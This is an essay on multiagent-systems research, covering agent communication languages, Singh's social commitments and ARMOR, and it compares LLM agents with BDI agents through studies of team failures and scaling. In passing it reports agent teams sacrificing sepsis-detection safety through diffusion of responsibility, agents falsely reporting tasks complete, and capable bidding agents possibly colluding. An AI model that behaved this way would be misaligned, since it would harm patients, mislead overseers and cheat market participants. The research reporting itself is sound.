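Rosenschein and Zlotkin found that a lottery can remove this temptation. The lottery picks one postman to deliver everything, with odds that maximise the product of the two postmen's expected savings. If both are honest, the odds are even and each expects to travel 4 km. If the first postman hides his east letter, his chance of doing the whole round falls to 3/8, but the rest of the time he has to deliver that letter himself. He can then expect to travel 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 km, which is further than if he had been honest. Other lies require different rules, and much of the book works out which deals are safe against which lies.

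### Languages for agents

An auction between firms also needs messages that both sides interpret the same way. Around 1990 the US defence research agency DARPA funded the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). KQML is an outer language of message types, such as *ask-if*, wrapped around content written in another language (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne 2013, course slides). The idea of message types comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising or ordering.

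KQML split into dialects, and a new body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, tried to prevent a repeat by giving every message type a formal meaning. In the standard that FIPA (2002) published for its language, FIPA-ACL, an agent *i* may *inform* an agent *j* of φ under three conditions:

- *i* believes φ.
- *i* intends that *j* should come to believe φ.
- *i* does not already believe that *j* has any knowledge of whether φ is true.

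In the notation of the standard, the first and third conditions are

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

where Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ that *j* is uncertain but leans one way. The effect *i* is aiming for is Bⱼφ, that *j* believes φ. The standard doesn't promise this effect. *j* may conclude only that *i* believes φ and wants *j* to believe it, and the rest depends on how far *j* trusts *i*.

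Many of the other message types reduce to *inform*. When a contractor sends *agree*, for instance, it formally informs the manager that it intends to do the job. If it then does nothing, it has broken no rule of the language, provided it had the intention when it sent the message. A footnote excludes agents that might not want to be sincere from the specification's scope, so the specification doesn't cover much of the bargaining between agents with rival owners.

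### Singh's objection

Since 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh has argued that nobody can enforce a standard of this kind. Singh writes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that the beliefs and intentions of autonomous agents from different builders "cannot be uniformly determined". Suppose A informs the manager that the road is flooded, and the road turns out to be dry. A complied with the standard if it was mistaken, but not if it lied. The manager can't tell which, and A's source code may not show which either, since many programs store nothing labelled as a belief.

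Inferring beliefs from behaviour doesn't help much, because almost anything can be described as having beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to.

The third condition causes trouble of its own. A seller may want to close a deal by repeating the agreed price, but it believes that the buyer already knows the price, so it may not *inform* the buyer of it. (Singh (2018), in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, overstates this condition slightly. The slides require the sender to believe that the receiver doesn't know, while FIPA only forbids informing an agent that the sender thinks does know.)

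The objection rules out such a language as a public standard, but a team that builds all its own agents can still use one, because the team can make its agents sincere and inspect their beliefs.

### Commitments that outsiders can check

Singh's alternative defines the meaning of messages in terms of *social commitments*. A social commitment is something one agent owes another, whereas the commitment strategies of BDI agents concern how firmly an agent keeps to its own plans. Singh argues in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a social commitment can exist regardless of what either agent believes or intends. It has a *debtor* (the agent that owes it), a *creditor* (the agent it is owed to), a condition that triggers it, and a result that the debtor must bring about.

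A's bid in the road auction can serve as an example:

C(A, manager, award at a price of 6, survey delivered by Friday)

1. **Created.** A sends its offer. The commitment is now active but conditional, and A doesn't yet have to do anything.
2. **Detached.** The manager awards the job at 6. The condition now holds, so A owes the survey outright.
3. **Discharged.** A delivers the survey on Thursday, and the commitment ends.

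If Friday passes without a survey, A has violated the commitment. If the manager never makes the award, the offer expires, as in the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes. In Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), the creditor can also release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else, and another agent can take over the debt.

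Anyone with a record of the messages and the delivery can check all this without inspecting A's program. The method still depends on what the parties can observe, so if A withdraws its offer while the award is on its way, the two sides may disagree in good faith about whether A owes anything.

### Norms and institutions

A commitment that nobody enforces is little use against a dishonest contractor. Singh therefore includes in each commitment the group in which it arises, so that the parties can appeal to that group if they have a dispute. On eBay, for example, a seller commits to ship the goods to the buyer, and eBay may penalise a seller who doesn't.

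Singh also treats norms as commitments, which a member makes to the group as a whole. The group can waive such a commitment, but the member can't cancel it. An agent takes on these commitments when it joins the group in a role, such as seller.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter agents from breaking their promises. Suppose another customer offers A 9 for the day that A has promised to the manager for 6. Breaking the promise would earn A an extra 3, so the fine has to exceed 3 if the market catches every breach, and 6 if it catches half of them. An *electronic institution* can instead make some breaches impossible. In one that Spanish researchers modelled on a fish auction, software sits between each agent and the market and passes on only the messages the rules allow at that point. Such software can enforce rules about messages, but it can't make a contractor survey a road.

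### The practical record

The field's best-known deployment, ARMOR, came from research on agents with competing interests. Police at Los Angeles airport began using the program, developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. It models security as a game in which an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target.

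Suppose one dog team guards two terminals. A successful attack would do 6 units of damage at the first and 3 at the second, and the team always stops an attack where it is patrolling. If the team always guards the first terminal, the attacker strikes the second and does 3 damage. If it splits its time evenly, the attacker strikes the first and does an average of 3. If it spends two thirds of its time at the first, an attack on either terminal does an average of 2. The schedule is random, so an attacker who watches the patrols can't tell where the team will be tomorrow.

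In January 2009, police found firearms in several cars at the checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled. This shows that the police put the schedules into practice, but not that they would have found fewer guns with another schedule or that ARMOR deterred anyone. ARMOR is also a planning tool for human officers and does not need agents that exchange messages.

Projects that built societies of agents often struggled. Wooldridge and Jennings's 1998 paper, *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, drew on a decade of such work, though they admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. They said developers could have built every agent system they knew of just as easily by other means. Managers were starting projects because of market forecasts, with no clear idea what the agents were for. Developers also used too many agents. Ten agents that can all talk to one another have 45 channels between them, and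 with more than about ten agents, the system's behaviour can become too complex to manage.

Almost every project Wooldridge and Jennings had come across spent a significant part of its budget on basic infrastructure, which often did little more than pass KQML-like messages across a network. By the time the infrastructure worked, developers had little time or enthusiasm left for the agents. Wooldridge and Jennings advised developers to use existing technology and to adopt KQML where they could, because agents from different organisations could not communicate if they used home-made languages.

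FIPA's standards were meant to solve that problem, and the organisation had 56 members in June 2002. But a platform could adopt FIPA's message format without implementing the meanings defined for the messages. JADE, a widely used platform for building agents, follows the format, but the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* notes that JADE did not explicitly take the semantics of FIPA's message language into account. The add-on was written to supply basic checks, such as rejecting an *inform* message whose content is an action instead of a statement.

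Later assessments from inside the field are modest. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) that before large language models arrived, people often considered agents a niche or "exotic" area of computing, and that some of the classical platforms have fallen behind current software engineering standards. Singh came to doubt the idea of a general-purpose agent language and preferred to define the messages for each kind of business separately, in terms of the commitments they create.

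## What LLM agents take from this tradition and what they leave out

An LLM agent makes its decisions mainly with a large language model that can call software tools. The models described earlier wrote plans or translated messages for a BDI interpreter, but most LLM agents have no such interpreter. They run inside a simpler program, usually called a *harness*, which passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls.

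Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the loop formally. At step *t* the model reads the history hₜ, which begins with the task, and chooses a tool call αₜ. The tool returns an observation oₜ, and the harness adds both to the history:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by (αₜ, oₜ)

The harness cuts some of the history if it exceeds the context window, the most text the model can read at once. Most parts of a BDI agent have a rough counterpart in this loop.

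| BDI part | Closest counterpart in an LLM agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Text in the context window, plus saved notes | Old and new versions of a fact can sit side by side |
| Desires | Standing instructions and the user's request | The model settles conflicts afresh each time it reads them |
| Intentions | A task list or written plan | The model can ignore or rewrite it at any step |
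| Plan library | What the model learned in training, plus saved procedures | The harness checks no triggers or preconditions |
| Events | User messages, tool results, messages from other agents | Little |
| Basic actions | Tool calls | Little |
| Commitment strategy | None outside the model | The model decides when to stop |

For the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a harness that even has an event queue for each agent, much as PRS did. An agent works on an event until the model stops producing text and tool calls. The run ends when every queue is empty or time runs out. Neither condition tests whether a goal has succeeded or become impossible, whereas steps 6 and 7 of Rao and Georgeff's loop do. The model may well detect either outcome, but nothing forces it to act on it.

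Failure records suggest that this matters. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled the failures in 1,642 records of LLM teams at work. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, failure to recognise that the task was complete 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. Poor memory may explain some of the repetition, but otherwise these agents held on to an intention too long or dropped it too soon. An enforced rule for when to drop an intention would help only if the agent could tell whether it had succeeded. Even under single-minded commitment, an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop early.

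### The case for putting the structure back

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2026) argues that LLM agents need the explicit models that multiagent research developed. In one example, an agent has to arrange a meeting with a particular person, finds that the person is busy, and books a meeting with someone else. A BDI agent's goal would name the person, so a meeting with anyone else would not count as success. An explicit goal also helps an agent decide when to give up. An agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris can stop once it has tried every reasonably direct route, instead of booking one via Rome.

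Dignum and Dignum would keep a traditional agent in charge and let an LLM handle the practical details of complicated actions, with the agent checking each result. They accept that such an agent will sometimes find no action to take. They think a wrong action is often worse than none, because other agents may build on it before anyone notices, and someone then has to work out what to undo.

They also list ten features of multiagent research and judge how far LLM agents have them. Seven of their verdicts look like this beside current systems:

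| Feature | Their verdict | What current systems have |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires, intentions | Not explicit | Notes and task lists in text; explicit records in some research prototypes |
| Communication protocols | Ad hoc | Standard message formats, with ordinary language inside |
| Joint planning | Shallow | A manager agent that splits up the work |
| Negotiation and argument | Absent | Debates in rounds between agents on the same side |
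| Norms and roles | Not modelled | Written roles, and tool permissions that the harness enforces |
| Voting | Not used | Majority votes over answers |
| Models of other agents' beliefs | Very rudimentary | Disputed, since much of the evidence concerns old models |

Some of these verdicts are too harsh. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, for example, the manager could read the shared files but only the coders had tools to edit them, so the manager's role had real limits. "Not used" is wrong about voting, although voting on which answer is correct differs from combining people's conflicting preferences, the problem that social choice theory studies.

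The other three features are mechanism design, game theory and trust between agents. The verdicts on these ("rarely applied", "minimal use" and "absent") are more accurate. All three matter most when agents have different interests, and the teams in the experiments below all work for one user.

### Ninety per cent, thirty times

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, a University of Utah report by Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), argues for structure by pointing out that a model with 90% reliability at each step has only about a 4% chance of completing 30 steps without an error. By the same arithmetic, checks that make each step more reliable could greatly improve that chance.

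| What the agent does about errors | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| Notices none | 0.9 | 4% |
| Catches half, retries once | 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945 | 18% |
| Catches all, retries once | 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99 | 74% |
| Catches all, retries up to twice | 0.999 | 97% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. A model that gets a step wrong because it misunderstood the question will probably get it wrong again. But the calculation can also overstate the risk of failure, because some errors do no harm and an agent may correct others later.

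Lawton and colleagues built an agent that stores its beliefs as named values and writes a plan in which every step has a condition to meet. After each step, a separate check tests the condition, and the agent replans if it isn't met. But about 90% of the conditions check only that a value with the right name exists, so they can't catch a wrong value. For example, when asked how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace, the agent in one run looked up the speed of light instead of his pace and answered with a tiny fraction of an hour.

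With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. It also got 5 right when it started with 52 saved plans, and 7 when it had three attempts and learned which answers were wrong. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to poor web searches and tool use. They didn't run a comparison without the BDI loop, so it's unclear whether the loop helped.

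They also claim that the problem lies in the architecture of language models and that larger models won't fix it. Evidence from late 2026 makes the strong form of this claim hard to defend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Without help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

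If a task had 30 steps, a 46% success rate would imply about 97.4% reliability per step. With 300 steps, which seems more realistic for hours of work, it would imply 99.7%. Either these agents make errors on far fewer than one in ten steps, or they catch and repair many of their errors. We can't tell which from the overall success rate. The large gap between kinds of work also suggests that no single per-step reliability figure describes a model well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

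Outside checks are still necessary, though. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In those cases people did some of the work that Lawton and colleagues want a BDI loop to do.

### Four objections to LLM "multiagent systems"

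*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) makes four criticisms of groups of LLM agents. Wooldridge, one of the founders of multiagent systems research, co-wrote the paper.

They start from the definition of an intelligent agent as reactive, proactive and social. They accept that LLMs are reactive and proactive but not that LLMs are social, because developers train each model alone to answer users and then script its cooperation through prompts. They illustrate the effect with studies in which models failed to work out what someone else believes. The main studies date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, but the point about training doesn't depend on them.

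The second objection is that most environments consist of text and suit only other LLMs, which La Malfa and colleagues found in a review of about 110 papers. They add that a model may respond differently to the same input, so nobody can guarantee that it will trigger a safety procedure. A designer can avoid this problem by having the harness trigger the procedure. Their examples of agents that hallucinate while working together come from two 2023 systems, Camel and MetaAgents.

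They also object that LLM agents mostly work in a fixed order or in parallel, so their designers don't address problems such as how an agent should handle new data that arrives before it has finished the last batch. This is no longer true of every system, since Srinivasan and colleagues' harness runs agents concurrently and queues their messages. The related complaint that agents communicate in ambiguous natural language still holds.

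Finally, researchers often call complex group behaviour "emergent" without measuring it, which makes it hard to tell real coordination from coincidence. Better models would not solve this problem, because it comes from the researchers' methods.

Two newer standards address part of the communication problem. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and tool providers use it to list what each tool does and what inputs it takes. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a description of its skills, accepts tasks, and reports whether each is in progress, completed or failed. As Cemri and colleagues note, the two protocols standardise the format of messages between different providers. They don't define what a sender must believe, as FIPA-ACL did, or what it owes the receiver, as Singh's social commitments do. A2A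 has no penalty for an agent that reports a task as completed when it isn't.

The content of a request can also remain ambiguous. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor, so their agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. If the host's agent doesn't know, it may try to help by asking the visitor and explaining who wants to know. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", but when the request is in ordinary English, the host's agent has to guess which is meant.

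### Why teams fail

Cemri and colleagues' study is known as MAST, after its taxonomy of failures. Six experts read 150 records of LLM teams, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and grouped the failures into 14 modes. Three of them then refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to label new records. An LLM labelled the full set, which covers seven frameworks (software for running teams of agents) and includes coding, mathematics and general tasks. In a test against the experts, the LLM found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

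The seven frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. About 44% of the labelled failures came from system design, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor checking of results. (La Malfa and colleagues quote 37% for misalignment from the same project.) The most common form of misalignment, at 13.2%, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which could just as easily happen to an agent working alone.

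In one recorded case, an agent that handled a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed to be in. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. A standard message format wouldn't have helped, because the two agents could already exchange messages.

Better organisation improved the results of ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clarifying the agents' roles so that the chief executive had the last word raised its success rate by 9.4%, and checking the product against the original objective raised it by 15.6%, both without changing the underlying model. The models tested were mostly GPT-4o and others of its period, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

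Srinivasan and colleagues tested newer models and examined safety. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would raise the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

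A team of one manager and eight coders sacrificed more safety than a single agent running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. It seemed to grow with capability in this task but not in a second one, recommending news without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

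The main cause in the sepsis task was *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder tended to stay within its assigned module. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it missed patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. A language model with access to each run's outcome had identified the behaviours. That access could have biased it, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

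Group chats and peer review didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably close it either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead resembles the debtor in a social commitment, because one named agent owes the result. A similar arrangement worked for teams writing consulting proposals. All the tests used Claude models and agents with a shared goal.

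### When a team is worth having

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models, one of which was unavailable for two benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

A team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% on financial analysis, against 34.9% for a single agent, because the team's members could research filings, news and other sources in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8% and a team that didn't communicate scored 17.0%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting was necessary.

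The single agent's score best predicted whether a team would help. When that score was above about 45%, adding agents usually made the result worse. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the later version of the study, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help in 94% of validation configurations, on two benchmarks for software and command-line work. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

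*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on agents that serve users under a written policy. The single agent did better than the team at every level of capability and cost much less. But only two of the test conditions fell clearly below 45%, so the study provides little evidence on whether teams help weak models. The team was also at a disadvantage because its planner wasn't given the descriptions of the tools it was planning for.

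Teams can look better than they are when researchers compare them with a single attempt by one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with one model that made several independent attempts. Data from one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, show why. A single attempt averaged 67.0%, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a vote over the same five agents' answers from before the debate reached 74.7%.

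### One owner or several

In the AAMAS keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalled the field's original metaphor, a team of experts who together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. Wooldridge sees renewed promise in the idea and cites DeepMind's co-Scientist, a research system organised this way.

The experiments weaken that picture for teams with a shared goal. Human experts are worth bringing together because each knows something the others don't, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent also sees the same evidence, no conversation between them can add information about the answer. Talking may help them use the evidence better, but one agent might do as well with more time to think. Splitting the evidence isn't enough either, since agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's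 test that held different pieces and then debated scored below random guessing. As models improve, a single agent will probably become the better choice for more tasks, although a team can still be useful when the work divides cleanly, as the financial research did.

None of this applies to agents with different owners. A buyer and a seller can't replace their two agents with one, however capable, unless they trust it with the prices each would accept. Dignum and Dignum describe trucks whose agents bid to deliver packages, with each job going to the truck that can do it most cheaply. If rival firms own the trucks, the case for paying the winner the second-lowest bid is the same whether a simple program or an LLM does the bidding. But this rule doesn't prevent collusion, and a more capable bidder might be better at colluding.

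The firms would also need enforceable commitments. A2A's status reports could provide some evidence of delivery, but they could not create the obligation or impose the penalty. All the team experiments described here used agents with a shared goal, so this part of the argument is based on the older theory, not on tests of LLM agents.
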